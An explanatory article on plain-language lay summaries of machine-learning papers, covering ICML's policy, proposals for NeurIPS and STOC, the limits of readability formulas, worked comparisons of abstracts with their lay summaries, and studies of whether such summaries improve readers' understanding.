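# Lay summaries and popular accounts of AI research: what readers gain and what the abstract lacks

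## What is a lay summary of an AI paper, and what is it for?

A lay summary, which many journals and studies call a plain language summary, is a short account of a research paper for readers outside its field. It accompanies the abstract, the short technical summary that authors write for specialists and place at the start of the paper. Biology and medicine have had lay summaries for well over a decade. They became common in machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data, only in 2025, when the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the field's leading conferences, began asking for one with every paper it accepts.

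A lay summary is one kind of popular account, or non-technical description of a research result. The other kinds are press releases, news stories, blog posts and videos, which probably reach far more people. Most readers of popular accounts are non-specialists, including scientists as well as members of the public, since a chemist or even a robotics researcher may have no training in a given machine-learning paper's subfield.

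### Who writes each text, and who checks it

The paper itself gets the closest check. Machine-learning researchers publish mainly through yearly conferences, which accept a paper only after other researchers have reviewed it. ICML aims for three reviews per paper and keeps authors and reviewers anonymous to each other. Its 2025 rules require reviewers to have research experience equivalent to a second-year graduate student's and at least two peer-reviewed papers as a primary author. ICML later publishes the reviews of accepted papers, so outsiders can read the reviewers' doubts.

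The volume of papers strains this system. ICML 2026 had over 24,000 papers and 17,000 reviewers, according to *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026). The conference banned some reviewers from using language models (AI systems trained to predict and produce text, such as those behind chatbots) and allowed others limited use. In a survey afterwards, 22.5% of respondents under the ban said they had used one anyway. But the choice of policy had almost no effect on scores or final decisions, so the rule-breaking may have had little effect on which papers got in.

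Reviewers see the abstract along with the paper and can object if its claims go beyond what the experiments support. Authors may revise their text after acceptance, provided the essential content stays the same. ICML asks for the lay summary only after a paper has been accepted, and its guidance on writing one includes no step for checking the summary against the paper. Readers who trust a summary because of the conference's name are therefore in practice trusting the authors.

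A university's or company's press office writes the press release, usually with help from the researchers, and the people who approve it generally gain from the attention it brings. A journalist writes a news story and an editor checks it; a careful journalist also calls a scientist who had no part in the work. *What the ICML 2026 Communications Chairs Were Up To* (Kamath, Gorman and Emerson, 2026) reports that roughly 30 journalists received press credentials for the conference, from over a dozen outlets ranging from *Nature* and *MIT Technology Review* to Korean business papers. The conference accepted 6,352 papers, according to the Chinese news report *ICML 精选 Spotlight Poster 汇总* (陈, 2026), which is more than 200 per journalist. Most of these papers will never get a news story, and the lay summary may be their only plain-language account.

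Explanatory blog posts and videos have the fewest rules. The researchers, their employer or an enthusiast unconnected to the work can make them, and nobody has to check them before they go online.

### What ICML asks for, and why

ICML introduced its lay summary policy in 2025 and kept it for 2026 with the same guidance. A summary can be at most 10 sentences or 200 words. Authors should write for an "informed layperson", in a way that a science journalist could follow. If every summary had been 200 words long, the 2026 conference alone would have produced about 1.3 million words.

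ICML argues for lay summaries on the grounds that machine learning is reshaping many parts of society, so researchers have a responsibility to make their knowledge accessible. It adds that misinformation spreads more easily where the public doesn't trust or understand science, and that researchers' own work may suffer when the public or the media misread it. A trustworthy account from the researchers themselves should help to improve public trust and understanding. ICML also hopes for a healthier debate and informed decisions about the technology.

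Apart from the appeal to responsibility, these are predictions about what readers will do, and ICML presents no evidence for them. They are also a lot to expect of 200 words. To prevent a misreading, a summary has to reach the person who would otherwise have misread the paper and include whatever that person would have got wrong. Often that is the scope of the result, meaning the models, tasks and conditions to which it applies. Yet in the same guidance ICML tells authors that the summary is meant to interest other people in the work and increase its reach, and compares it to a film trailer, which is an odd model for a text meant to prevent misinterpretation.

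### Earlier summaries, and AIhub

ICML had earlier examples to follow. *eLife*, a journal of biology and medicine, has published plain-language "digests" of its papers since it was founded in 2012. *Video abstracts and plain language summaries are more effective than graphical abstracts* (Bredbenner and Simon, 2019) outlines how the practice spread to the PLOS journals, *PNAS*, *Cell* and *Science*. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews the evidence on medical treatments, requires a plain language summary with each of its systematic reviews. Video abstracts began a little earlier, when *Cell* published the first in 2009. *Plain-language Summaries of Research*, eLife's collection of articles on the subject, lists over 50 journals and other organisations that publish such summaries.

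At *eLife*, the journal's editors write each digest using the authors' answers to a list of questions. The team had summarised more than 2,400 articles by the time it described its methods. Each digest therefore involves someone who has practice in writing and less at stake in the result than the authors. This also takes a lot of editorial work. By 2016 *eLife* was publishing too many papers to write a digest for each, and it cut back. ICML accepts several thousand papers at once, too many for an editorial staff of normal size to summarise. Having authors write the summaries makes it possible to cover them all, but removes the independent reader.

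AI researchers had already tried to reach the public another way, through the website AIhub, which went online in January 2020 with news, opinion pieces and tutorials. IIIA-CSIC (2020), a Spanish AI research institute, announced the launch and described the content as the work of people in the field, "without filter or intermediary". The aim was to reduce hype and let everyone take part in a meaningful discussion of AI in society. An independent non-profit association runs the site, with support from the field's main bodies, including the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), ICML's sister conference. The site was still active in 2026, when it covered that July's ICML with a round-up of participants' posts (AIhub, 2026). Doing without journalists removes one possible source of exaggeration, but also the people whose job includes asking whether a result is really new.

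### Two further moves in 2026

In a May 2026 position paper, *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act*, Rangarajan and Krishnan urge NeurIPS to follow ICML's example. They propose that the conference require a 100-word plain language summary next to each abstract, starting with a pilot in 2027. They intend it for readers with more background than ICML assumes, such as graduate students outside the paper's subfield. The summary could not use acronyms that exist only in the paper.

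Rangarajan and Krishnan base their case on how hard abstracts are to read. They used features such as sentence length and word length to compute readability scores for the abstracts of 24,772 NeurIPS papers. On the Flesch Reading Ease scale, which runs from 0 to 100 with higher scores for easier texts, the average fell from about 24 in 1987 to about 13 in 2024. A text that scores near 10 requires a doctoral-level reader. Acronyms in titles became roughly ten times as frequent over the same years.

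One of Rangarajan and Krishnan's own results suggests the opposite. When they had six language models rate the same abstracts for ease of reading, the ratings stayed roughly flat until 2022 and then rose. They attribute this to the models giving higher ratings to superficially smooth prose, which AI writing assistants are good at producing. That may be right, but the study had no human readers, so it didn't check either the formula or the models against them.

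The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, goes further for its 2027 meeting. Authors must explain each submission in a video of 20 to 30 minutes, with at least one of them visible on screen. In a document on the new policies, STOC's programme committee explains that AI tools have made it much easier to generate papers that solve important open problems, even for authors who do not understand the problem or the area. Such authors would probably be unable to answer basic questions when presenting the work. The main goal of the video is to make sure that authors understand their result and can present it properly.

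STOC treats a paper without a video as withdrawn. Its instructions to authors also allow reviewers to reject a paper solely because the talk is poor, although they need not watch it. AI may help with the slides and editing, but an author has to do the talking. The written paper remains "the primary object of review", according to the call for papers. STOC's public list of submissions has 1,665 entries, which would come to 555 hours of video at 20 minutes each. The committee describes its new policies as experiments.

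The videos go to the programme committee and its expert reviewers, and STOC will not release them to the public. Huiberts (2026) recalls in *The STOC Video* that from 2020 the conference asked authors for recorded talks that people could watch without travelling to the meeting. Those talks were closer to popular accounts. Under the 2027 rule, the explanation serves mainly as evidence about the author and only secondarily to inform the listener. A 200-word text could hardly provide such evidence, because a language model can write one in seconds.

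### Four purposes

People who call for lay summaries tend to run several purposes together, and a summary may serve one of them well and another badly.

The simplest purpose of a lay summary is to help readers learn what the researchers did and what they found. To test whether a summary does this, an experimenter can give some readers the summary and others the abstract, then ask both groups the same questions about the content.

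Helping readers judge a claim is harder. A reader may be able to repeat that an AI system beat doctors at a diagnosis without knowing whether to believe it. A fair test has to include summaries of both strong and weak results and measure whether readers trust the strong ones more. Summaries that raised trust in all results equally would fail this test, even though they would bring the greater public trust ICML hopes for.

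Summaries also exist to attract attention, and the evidence that they do consists of counts of views, readers, news stories and perhaps citations. These counts can mislead. Huiberts, a researcher in optimisation, spent half a week making a video about a STOC 2026 paper. YouTube showed 2,900 views, but the total viewing time was 41 hours, or about 114 complete playings of the 21-and-a-half-minute talk. Huiberts therefore compares the audience to a lecture room of 114 people. Viewing time still doesn't measure whether those who watched to the end understood the result.

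Finally, a summary can help scientists follow fields other than their own. Rangarajan and Krishnan mainly have this use in mind, and it may be the most common one in practice. Bredbenner and Simon cite a 2016 survey in which scientists outnumbered non-scientists six to one among readers of *eLife*'s digests. Summaries for this use have to be tested on scientists rather than the general public, because a working scientist already knows what a control group or a benchmark is. A useful test would be whether scientists can pick out, from summaries alone, the papers outside their specialty that deserve a full reading.

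### Two measures of understanding

Experiments on whether summaries inform readers use two measures that are easy to confuse. Tested comprehension is how well readers answer questions about the content, and perceived understanding is how well they say they understood it.

Bredbenner and Simon measured both comprehension and perceived understanding. Their study concerns biology, not machine learning, and showed 538 people an abstract, a plain language summary, a graphic or a video about research on HIV. They tested comprehension with six questions for each paper, one multiple-choice and five true-or-false. One false statement was that a technique for capturing infected cells is a type of cure, a mistake that a hopeful newspaper reader might make. To measure perceived understanding, they asked participants to rate the sentence "I understand this research more after reading this abstract" on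 a five-step scale from "not at all" to "very much", with the wording adapted to what they had seen.

Both quiz scores and readers' ratings of their own understanding can mislead. Someone who guesses at five true-or-false questions will get two or three right on average, and the multiple-choice question tested only whether readers knew which virus the research was about, so someone with a shallow grasp could still score well. A fluent text can make readers feel they understand the research even when they don't. In this experiment, all groups did well on the quiz, but people who had seen a plain language summary or a video rated their own understanding higher.

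The choice of measure therefore matters when judging whether a policy works. ICML's guidance to authors sets no measure of success. Rangarajan and Krishnan set two targets for NeurIPS: 95% of accepted papers should carry a proper summary, and readers should report in a survey that they better understand papers outside their own subfield. NeurIPS could meet both targets even if readers had learned nothing, because the survey records only how well they think they understand.

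## What does a lay summary add to the abstract, and what does it leave out?

Researchers keep an abstract short by leaving out what their colleagues already know, which is mostly what an outsider would need. For example, a paper on memorization won a best paper award at ICML 2024, and the key sentence of its abstract states a lower limit on the "CMI" of every learner with "excess error ϵ" in a "Lipschitz–bounded setting". The abstract spells out CMI as conditional mutual information but doesn't explain it. Even familiar words such as "learner" and "error" have technical meanings here.

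### Scoring the difficulty of abstracts

Nobody can read tens of thousands of abstracts to judge how hard they are, so researchers turn to readability formulas. Stricker, Chasiotis and colleagues (2020), in *Scientific abstracts and plain language summaries in psychology*, give the formula for Flesch Reading Ease:

Reading ease = 206.835 − (1.015 × words per sentence) − (84.6 × syllables per word)

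The usual threshold for plain English on the Flesch reading ease scale is 60. Rangarajan and Krishnan found that the most-cited tenth of NeurIPS abstracts average 22 words per sentence and 1.94 syllables per word. The formula starts at 206.8 and subtracts 1.015 × 22 = 22.3 points for sentence length and 84.6 × 1.94 = 164.1 points for word length, which leaves a score of about 20. Halving the length of every sentence would add only 11 points. To reach 60 without shorter sentences, authors would have to average 1.47 syllables per word, which is hard in a text full of words like "optimization" and "convolutional".

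By the same arithmetic, only one extra syllable in every eight words would be enough to cause the long decline at NeurIPS from about 24 to about 13, with sentence length unchanged. Still, all 15 formulas that Rangarajan and Krishnan tried showed the same trend, and readability declined more slowly in abstracts from outside machine learning. Promotional wording also became more common.

The figures on acronyms are easier to interpret because they are simple counts. Besides rising tenfold in NeurIPS titles, acronyms went from about 1 per 100 words in the abstracts in 1987 to 2.8 in 2024. Medical abstracts have even more, at 4.3 per 100 words, but many of those are widely used, such as RCT for randomised controlled trial. About 89% of the acronyms in NeurIPS abstracts appear fewer than ten times in the whole collection, compared with 79% across science, so a reader who learns one will probably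 never need it again.

It is less certain that abstracts have become harder for people to read. Rangarajan and Krishnan discount the language-model ratings that showed no decline, and cite the study from which they took the method, but that study's main finding favours the models. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cachola, Khashabi and Dredze, 2025) compared eight formulas and five language models with people's ratings of 60 summaries of scientific papers. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, Flesch Reading Ease correlated with the human ratings at 0.29, and Flesch–Kincaid, a related formula that gives an American school grade, at 0.16. The language models scored between 0.45 and 0.56.

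The test covered only sixty summaries of ten papers, and it can't rule out that polished AI writing has misled the models since 2022. But it is a poor basis for trusting the formulas over the models. The level of difficulty is less open to dispute than the trend. Cachola and colleagues had their best model rate ten collections of scientific texts from 1 to 5 for ease of reading, and computer science abstracts came last, with an average of 1.31.

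Flesch–Kincaid ranked those same abstracts second easiest of the ten, after a set of summaries for children. The formula measures only word and sentence length, so short acronyms improve the score even if readers don't know what they mean. Cachola and colleagues cite a medical abstract, full of terms like "GCDC" and "SPE", that scored at the reading level of a 15-year-old. A children's text about wind power scored at graduate level, probably because of long words such as "electricity".

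Readability formulas have other failures that follow from their arithmetic. Shuffling the words within each sentence or replacing "increased" with "decreased" leaves the score unchanged, so a false summary can score as well as a true one. Explaining a term may even lower the score, since it makes the sentence longer. As *Readability Research* (2021) points out, such formulas predict difficulty before anyone has read the text, so they can't show whether a change helped readers.

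### More background, fewer results

In *Making Science Simple*, Goldsack, Zhang and colleagues (2022) compared what sentences are for in abstracts and lay summaries. They used two collections of biomedical papers: 27,525 from the PLOS journals, where authors write the lay summaries, and 4,828 from *eLife*, where editors do. They trained a classifier on medical abstracts whose sentences were already labelled, then used it to label every sentence in the abstracts and lay summaries of both collections.

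| Share of sentences | PLOS abstracts | PLOS lay summaries | eLife abstracts | eLife lay summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 35.4% | 58.1% | 41.1% | 55.0% |
| Objective | 0.8% | 0.5% | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| Methods | 10.3% | 6.2% | 6.7% | 6.2% |
| Results | 34.8% | 17.9% | 30.6% | 18.2% |
| Conclusions | 18.8% | 17.3% | 20.6% | 18.8% |

More than half of a typical lay summary is background, and most of the space for it comes from shortening the results. Conclusions take up nearly the same share as in the abstract, so lay readers get the interpretation with much less of the evidence behind it.

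The classifier learned from abstracts, so it may make more mistakes on lay summaries, where a result in everyday words can look like background. Such mistakes probably don't explain the whole difference, since the share of sentences reporting results fell by about half in PLOS and by two fifths in *eLife*. But a smaller share needn't mean less information in total. An *eLife* digest averages nearly 16 sentences, about three of which report results. A PLOS summary averages eight, with one or two reporting results. At the same proportions, a summary at ICML's ten-sentence limit would have fewer than two.

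Goldsack and colleagues also found that most words in the abstract don't reappear in the lay summary. About a quarter of the nouns that occur in only one PLOS abstract, usually specialised terms, carry over. Exact figures rarely do. Lay summaries also contain more wording that appears nowhere in the article than abstracts do. This is natural, because researchers leave background for outsiders out of their papers, but it makes a summary harder to check. *Retrieval augmentation of large language models for lay language generation* (2022) presents about 63,000 pairs of biomedical abstracts and lay summaries, with a subset for material that is absent from the abstracts. A reviewer who had only the abstract would have nothing to compare that material with.

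In machine learning, ICML's instructions push authors the same way. ICML recommends a three-step formula in which authors explain what problem prompted the research, how they tackled it and why it matters. None of these steps covers what they found. ICML illustrates the formula with a fictional 50-word summary, in which researchers build a satellite system to monitor methane emissions in remote places. The summary ends with the hope that this will help to identify new sources quickly, without reporting whether the system has detected any methane.

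### ICML's example on memorization

ICML's guidance also includes two real abstracts next to lay summaries of the same papers. ICML chose these summaries as models, so they are probably better than average. They differ from the abstracts in five kinds of ways: adding background, explaining a term, dropping a detail, adding a purpose or altering a claim.

One pair concerns the prize-winning paper on memorization, *Information Complexity of Stochastic Convex Optimization*. In it, Attias, Dziugaite and colleagues (2024) ask how much an algorithm that learns well has to reveal about its training data. They study convex problems, in which a graph of the algorithm's error is shaped like a bowl, with no smaller dips where the algorithm could get stuck.

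Conditional mutual information (CMI) measures how much an algorithm memorizes its training data. Each training example is paired with a fresh one from the same source, and a coin toss decides which of the two the algorithm trains on. CMI is how many bits of information the algorithm's output gives about the coin tosses to someone who can see all the pairs. Each pair can add at most one bit.

They prove that the algorithm may need a CMI of at least a constant times 1/ε² to bring its error within ε of the best possible. Halving ε quadruples this minimum. Under an extra condition on the shape of the bowl, called strong convexity, the minimum is proportional to 1/ε, so halving ε only doubles it. The number of training examples that an efficient algorithm needs grows at the same rate, so such an algorithm has to memorize a constant fraction of its training set, however large the set is.

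The table sets the parts of the abstract against what became of them in the lay summary.

| Abstract | Lay summary | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|
| Topic: memorization and learning | A question: how much do good algorithms have to reveal about their data? | Purpose added |
| Stochastic convex optimization | "some learning problems" | Detail dropped |
| Conditional mutual information | "a mathematical tool" for measuring memorization | Term explained, in part |
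| Earlier researchers' framework and open question | Absent | Detail dropped |
| Lower bounds of 1/ε² and 1/ε | "some memorization is necessary" | Detail dropped, claim altered |
| No account of earlier views | Scientists thought that algorithms should avoid memorizing, like a good student | Background added |
| An adversary that can identify training examples | Absent | Detail dropped |
| Limits of "generalization bounds based on CMI" | CMI can't always explain why an algorithm succeeds, "contrary to what was previously believed" | Term explained, claim altered |
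| "incompressibility of samples" in convex problems | Limits to how far one can compress training data | Term explained, detail dropped |
| No general significance | Implications for judging predictions on new data | Purpose added |

The lay summary's phrase "some learning problems" is accurate. Attias and colleagues construct a particular problem and prove that, for any accurate algorithm, some source of data forces it to memorize. The abstract's key sentence refers to "every learner" without limiting the claim to some problems, so the lay summary is more precise here. But the lay summary doesn't mention convexity, so a reader who has heard of chatbots reciting passages from books might conclude that mathematicians have proved this unavoidable. Attias and colleagues regard convex problems as a useful model of modern machine learning, but training a chatbot is not a convex problem and their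 proof doesn't cover it.

Without the lower bounds, the summary states a weaker result. "Some memorization" could mean three examples out of a million, whereas the theorem is about a constant fraction. The writer could have kept most of this without symbols, for instance by writing that the more accurate the algorithm has to be, the more examples it must memorize.

As part of the background, the summary compares an algorithm that memorizes its data to a student who learns the homework solutions by heart "instead of grasping the underlying concepts". The analogy quickly shows an outsider why researchers used to regard memorization as a fault, which the abstract doesn't explain. But it illustrates the old view, and the paper's finding is that on some problems an algorithm can't do well without memorizing. Readers tend to remember a vivid comparison better than the sentence around it, and anyone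 who remembers only the student will think the finding was the opposite.

The analogy also gives the wrong idea of memorization. A student who has memorized solutions can recite them. In the paper, an algorithm has memorized an example if an outsider who inspects the result can tell that the example was in the training set, even if the outsider can't recover the example itself.

The summary twice calls the main result surprising. The abstract doesn't, but the paper does, so the writer had some basis for the word. The paper also acknowledges that several studies since 2020 had already suggested that memorization might be necessary, which the summary leaves out. The summary's phrase "contrary to what was previously believed" is harder to defend, because three of the same researchers had co-written a 2023 paper showing that CMI fails to explain the success of gradient descent, a standard training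 method, on convex problems. The 2024 paper extends this to every algorithm that learns from as few examples as possible. That is a big step, but a reader of the summary would think the whole idea was new.

Perhaps the lay summary's oddest omission is the adversary, a procedure that identifies many of the training examples with few false positives. Nothing else in the abstract has such obvious relevance to the public. If the training data were medical records, someone with access to the finished program might be able to tell whose records they were.

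### ICML's example on image recognition

The other pair concerns an older paper, which received ICML's Test of Time award in 2024. In *DeCAF*, Donahue, Jia and colleagues (2013) started with a neural network (a program made of layers of simple calculations) that had learned to sort photographs of objects into 1,000 categories. They fed it new images and recorded the numbers, known as features, that one of its late layers produced. Without changing the network, they then trained a much simpler program to do a different task using only these features.

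The lay summary opens with background that specialists don't need, explaining that researchers teach computers to analyse images by training them on large collections of labelled pictures. It then adds a purpose by describing how the team "wondered" whether this ability would carry over to other tasks. Its example of such a task, telling a room from a forest, makes the problem look far too easy. In the paper's test on scenes, the program had to choose among 397 categories, including abbeys, diners and mosques.

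The lay summary explains several terms in everyday language. It describes "semantic clustering" as things being "grouped together", which is clear and fair. "Features" become the program's "internal understanding of images", which is easier to picture than a list of numbers, but the paper doesn't settle whether such a program understands anything. "Network parameters" become "settings", which suggests options a user can adjust, although they are numbers the network learned in training.

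The summary leaves out the comparison between layers, which would matter to anyone wanting to use the method. In one object recognition test, accuracy was about 63% with features from the fifth layer and about 84% with features from the sixth.

The claim about performance changes most. According to the abstract, the results "significantly outperform the state-of-the-art on several important vision challenges". In the lay summary, the method worked "really well, even better than existing methods in some cases". A reader would assume that it lost in other cases. In fact Donahue and colleagues beat the best earlier results they cite on all four sets of images:

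- They recognised everyday objects with 86.9% accuracy, against 84.3% for the previous best method.
- They identified bird species with 65.0% accuracy, against 56.8%, after combining their features with an existing technique for locating parts of the bird.
- They recognised office items in webcam pictures, after training mostly on images from Amazon, with about 81% accuracy, against 59% for an earlier neural-network method.
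- They classified scenes with 40.9% accuracy, against 38.0%.

So "in some cases" is too weak, and "really well" is too strong, at least for scenes, where the program was wrong more often than right. With 397 categories, 40.9% was a good score in 2013, but a lay reader can't know that "really well" includes it. One number would have prevented both misunderstandings, but the abstract has no numbers either, so a writer working only from the abstract couldn't have supplied one.

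The summary also adds the word "surprisingly", but Donahue and colleagues chose this network because they suspected that its late layers would produce very strong features, and the tests confirmed this. The summary widens the audience for the software from "vision researchers" to "anyone". Since it doesn't give the paper's date, readers could easily take "existing methods" to mean those of 2024 rather than 2013.

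### How plain are published lay summaries?

The DeCAF summary is much easier to read than the abstract. Average sentence length drops from 33 words to 21, and the Flesch score rises from about 2 to about 42, based on a hand count of syllables. The average gain in readability is smaller in larger collections of lay summaries.

The smallest difference is at *PNAS*, a general science journal that prints a "significance statement" of up to 120 words with each paper. *From Complexity to Clarity* (Markowitz, 2024) compared these statements with the abstracts of the same 34,584 papers. The statements averaged 12.96 on the Flesch scale and the abstracts 12.49, a gain an author could match by cutting one word from every second sentence.

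On a broader index that also took account of common words and informal style, the statements were simpler than the abstracts by 0.31 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random statement would be simpler than a random abstract about 59% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. However, *PNAS* asks authors to write the statements for scientists outside their specialty rather than for the general public.

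In psychology, Stricker and colleagues found a larger gain. Across 103 pairs from two journals, the average Flesch score rose from 15.4 for abstracts to 23.6 for lay summaries, which is still well within the "very difficult" range. The summaries were also about 50% longer than the abstracts, at 278 words against 183, so some of their benefit may come from having more room to explain.

Who writes the summary may matter more than the field. Goldsack and colleagues found that authors' summaries in PLOS journals were barely easier to read than the abstracts, with a Flesch–Kincaid grade of 14.8 compared with 15.0. At *eLife*, which uses professional editors, the grade fell from 15.6 to 10.9. Cachola and colleagues found a similar gap using a language model as a judge. It rated *eLife*'s digests 3.2 out of 5, PLOS summaries 2.1, and ordinary medical abstracts 2.0. *eLife*'s digests are also twice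 as long and cover only selected papers, so the editors may not account for the whole difference. Still, this is a bad sign for ICML, which relies on authors and allows them about as many words as PLOS does.

Summaries of British health research are also meant for the general public, and most are hard to read. Lang (2025), in *Jargon and Readability in Plain Language Summaries of Health Research*, examined 1,241 summaries of projects funded by the National Institute for Health and Care Research. The average Flesch score was 39.0, which suits a university student, and only 2.8% of the summaries reached the threshold for plain English. Lang also measured jargon by how often each word appeared on the BBC's websites, and found 21.7% of the summaries suitable for general readers. Only 5.3% both did well on jargon and scored above 50 for readability, a threshold that still includes "fairly difficult"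 texts.

The funder had told authors to avoid jargon and keep sentences short, yet scores showed no upward trend between 2014 and 2022. The best predictor of a readable summary was a readable summary in the original funding application, often written years before. That suggests some research teams are better at writing readable summaries than others, and that a page of advice like ICML's does little for the rest.

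Lang acknowledges that both measures have limits. The jargon test looks at single words, so it misses "confidence interval" because both words are fairly common. For the same reason, it would miss much machine learning vocabulary, such as "training set" or "deep network". Lang also warns that different software can give different scores for the same text. This may partly explain why Rangarajan and Krishnan put NeurIPS abstracts at about grade 16 on the Flesch–Kincaid scale, while Cachola and colleagues put computer science abstracts at 11.5. Comparing abstracts with summaries within one study is therefore safer than comparing scores across studies.

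There appears to be no published analysis of ICML's lay summaries as a body, although the conference has collected them for two years. The closest resource is *SciZoom* (2026), a collection of 44,946 papers from leading AI conferences, including 7,695 from ICML. It contains abstracts, lists of contributions and the one-line "TL;DR" summaries that some authors supply, which differ from lay summaries. Goldsack and colleagues' method would show with little effort whether ICML's summaries also give more space to background and less to results. Finding altered claims like those in the DeCAF example would require people who know the field to check a sample of summaries against the full papers, because the abstract alone would not have shown that DeCAF won on all four tests.

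## Do non-specialists understand more after reading one?

Studies in medicine, biology and psychology have usually found that lay summaries modestly improve readers' understanding. People who read a lay summary tend to answer a few more questions correctly than people who read the abstract, and they rate their own understanding higher. But readers learn almost nothing from some lay summaries.

### A new format against an old one

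One of the largest effects comes from a comparison of two kinds of lay summary. In *A summary to communicate evidence from systematic reviews to the public* (2015), Santesso, Rader and colleagues recruited 143 members of the public in Canada, Norway, Spain, Argentina and Italy. Each person read a summary of a Cochrane systematic review, a study that gathers and weighs all the trials of a treatment. They were randomly assigned either the format Cochrane used at the time or a new one. The new format included some background on the illness and the treatment, a description of the results in words, and a table with absolute numbers and a rating of the quality of the evidence.

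With the new format, 53% of readers understood the benefits, the harms and the quality of the evidence, compared with 18% with the old one. The median reader answered three of the five questions correctly instead of one. If the groups were about equal in size, the gap of 35 percentage points has a margin of error of roughly 15 points either way, so even the low end, about 20 points, is large. The gap didn't depend on readers' education.

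The old format was also a plain language summary, and the typical reader correctly answered one question in five after reading it. If a conference required a lay summary with every paper, readers might understand no more than that.

Santesso and colleagues changed several things at once, so it is hard to tell which part of the new format helped. *Plain language summaries* (Stoll, Kerwer and colleagues, 2022), a review of research on the subject, makes this point and notes that the new format added numbers to the verbal account of the results. Some of the gap between the formats may therefore come from content rather than wording, because readers of the old format could not report figures it didn't include.

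The new format also had more preparation than usual. Stoll and colleagues describe an earlier study in which several of the same researchers showed three drafts to 34 members of the public in four countries. Most people preferred the draft that combined words with a table of numbers and symbols. Participants had trouble with effect sizes and confidence intervals, and with the difference between a review and a single study, and revisions only partly fixed this. Even in the 2015 trial, few readers in either group understood what the summary was for.

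### Lay summaries against abstracts

For a journal or conference that already prints abstracts, the more useful comparison is between the abstract and the lay summary. *Straight From the Scientist's Mouth* (Kerwer, Chasiotis and colleagues, 2021) compared the two with 166 people, whom Stoll and colleagues describe as students. Each person read both abstracts and lay summaries of individual studies from a psychology journal. Differences in ability between readers therefore mostly cancel out, and the sample gives more information than it would if half had read only abstracts and half only lay summaries.

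The students found the lay summaries easier to understand and more credible, and they understood the findings more accurately. They also felt more confident in their ability to make a decision, which is not necessarily a good thing. Summaries with subheadings led to better ratings and better scores on the knowledge questions than summaries without them.

Students have more practice than most people at reading about unfamiliar research, but the benefit in psychology isn't confined to them. Kerwer also led a study in which 2,451 people from the general population read summaries of psychological meta-analyses, which statistically combine the results of many studies. These readers, too, preferred lay summaries to abstracts and learned more from them.

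Student midwives are the main exception. In *Do Cochrane summaries help student midwives understand the findings*, Alderdice, McNeill and colleagues (2016) gave 813 of them, at nine universities in the UK and Ireland, either the abstracts or the lay summaries of two Cochrane reviews, one with a clear finding and one with an uncertain finding. The students then picked the statement that described each review's main finding. A panel of experts had decided the correct answers.

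With the clear review, 64.2% of people who read the lay summary chose correctly, compared with 59.6% of those who read the abstract. With the uncertain review, abstract readers did slightly better, at 42.7% compared with 39.3%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

This doesn't necessarily contradict the results from psychology. With about 400 students in each group, the trial could reliably detect only a difference of about ten points. The confidence interval for the clear review runs from just below zero to 11 points in favour of the lay summary, so the result is compatible with a modest benefit. Midwifery students also know much of the vocabulary already, so they need less of it explained.

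Students' understanding differed much more between the two reviews than between the two kinds of text. About six in ten identified the clear finding, but only about four in ten identified the uncertain one. The reviews covered different subjects, so uncertainty may not fully explain the gap. Alderdice and colleagues also removed the authors' conclusions from half of the texts. According to Stoll and colleagues, this made no difference with the clear review, but with the uncertain one, readers of the lay summary did worse without the conclusions. Apparently, people can work out from the results that a treatment helps, but need to be told explicitly when the evidence is inconclusive.

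Stoll and colleagues searched the literature up to July 2021 and found 33 articles reporting studies of lay summaries. The studies' methods differed too much to calculate an average effect. Most of the research concerned medicine, and many of the samples were small or highly educated. The texts tested also vary. *A new dimension of simplified science communication* (2025) points out that researchers who test "simplified" science have variously translated technical terms, cut difficult information or borrowed articles from popular magazines.

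Many studies in this field measure only what readers like. *Strategies for communicating scientific evidence on healthcare to managers and the population* (2023), a literature review, includes a survey in which health managers scored two new templates for research summaries at about 86 out of 100 for usability, against 56 for the traditional one. A usability score doesn't measure whether the managers learned more. Stoll and colleagues cite three trials that measured both what readers liked and what they learned. Readers enjoyed infographics more than lay summaries and found them more user-friendly, but learned no more from them.

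### What four out of six means

In Bredbenner and Simon's HIV experiment, quiz scores differed little between the abstract, lay summary, graphic and video. The statistically significant differences favoured the lay summaries and videos. Those two formats had a clearer advantage in perceived understanding, for both papers and among both scientists and non-scientists. Typical quiz scores for lay summaries and videos were 4 or 5 out of 6, which is less impressive once guessing is taken into account.

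Someone guessing at random would average 2.5 points on the five true-or-false statements. The multiple-choice question offered three viruses and "I don't know", so picking a virus at random would add a third of a point on average, for a total of about 2.8.

In practice, anyone who had glanced at a text about HIV would answer the question about the virus correctly. A reader who learned nothing else and guessed on the five true-or-false statements would score 3.5 out of 6 on average (1 + 2.5). For both papers, three of the five statements were false, so a reader who knew the virus and marked every statement "false" would score 4.

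Suppose a reader knows the answers to some number *k* of the five statements and guesses the rest. The expected score is then

1 + *k* + (5 − *k*)/2 = 3.5 + *k*/2

Each fact learned adds only half a point, because a guesser would have been right half the time anyway. A score of 4 corresponds to learning one fact out of five, and a score of 5 to learning three. A typical score of 4 is therefore weak evidence that people learned much, but a one-point difference between two groups would mean that one group had learned two more facts out of five, which is a lot. The quiz makes everybody look fairly well informed and understates the differences between formats.

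The formula assumes that people who don't know an answer guess at random. But some of the false statements were tempting, such as the one about a cure, and a reader who believed them would score lower than one who guessed. Bredbenner and Simon did not test a group that had read nothing, which would have shown how people score without a summary. Maguire, Clarke and Tully (2015), in *Reading or listening to review summaries*, partly addressed this problem in a similar experiment on Cochrane reviews. They asked people what they expected the key finding to be before giving them a text, to separate what readers learned from what they already believed.

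Prior knowledge matters here because Bredbenner and Simon used snowball recruitment, in which people pass an invitation along. Bredbenner posted the survey on social media, and they emailed science outreach groups and everyone at Rockefeller University. Two thirds of the participants had careers in or related to science. Both HIV papers also came from Rockefeller, so a few participants may have known the work or the people who did it. The sample probably included few people who find science intimidating.

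Bredbenner and Simon lost some of the readers they most needed because of a fault in the online form. In four of the survey's eight versions, only scientists saw both papers, while everyone else saw just one. They corrected this soon after they began to publicise the survey, but the second paper had 446 readers instead of 538, and all of the missing readers were non-scientists or people in science-related jobs. Only 18 people with science-related jobs watched the video about the second paper. The comparisons between formats are still fair, because Bredbenner and Simon analysed each career group separately, but they are less precise for the second paper.

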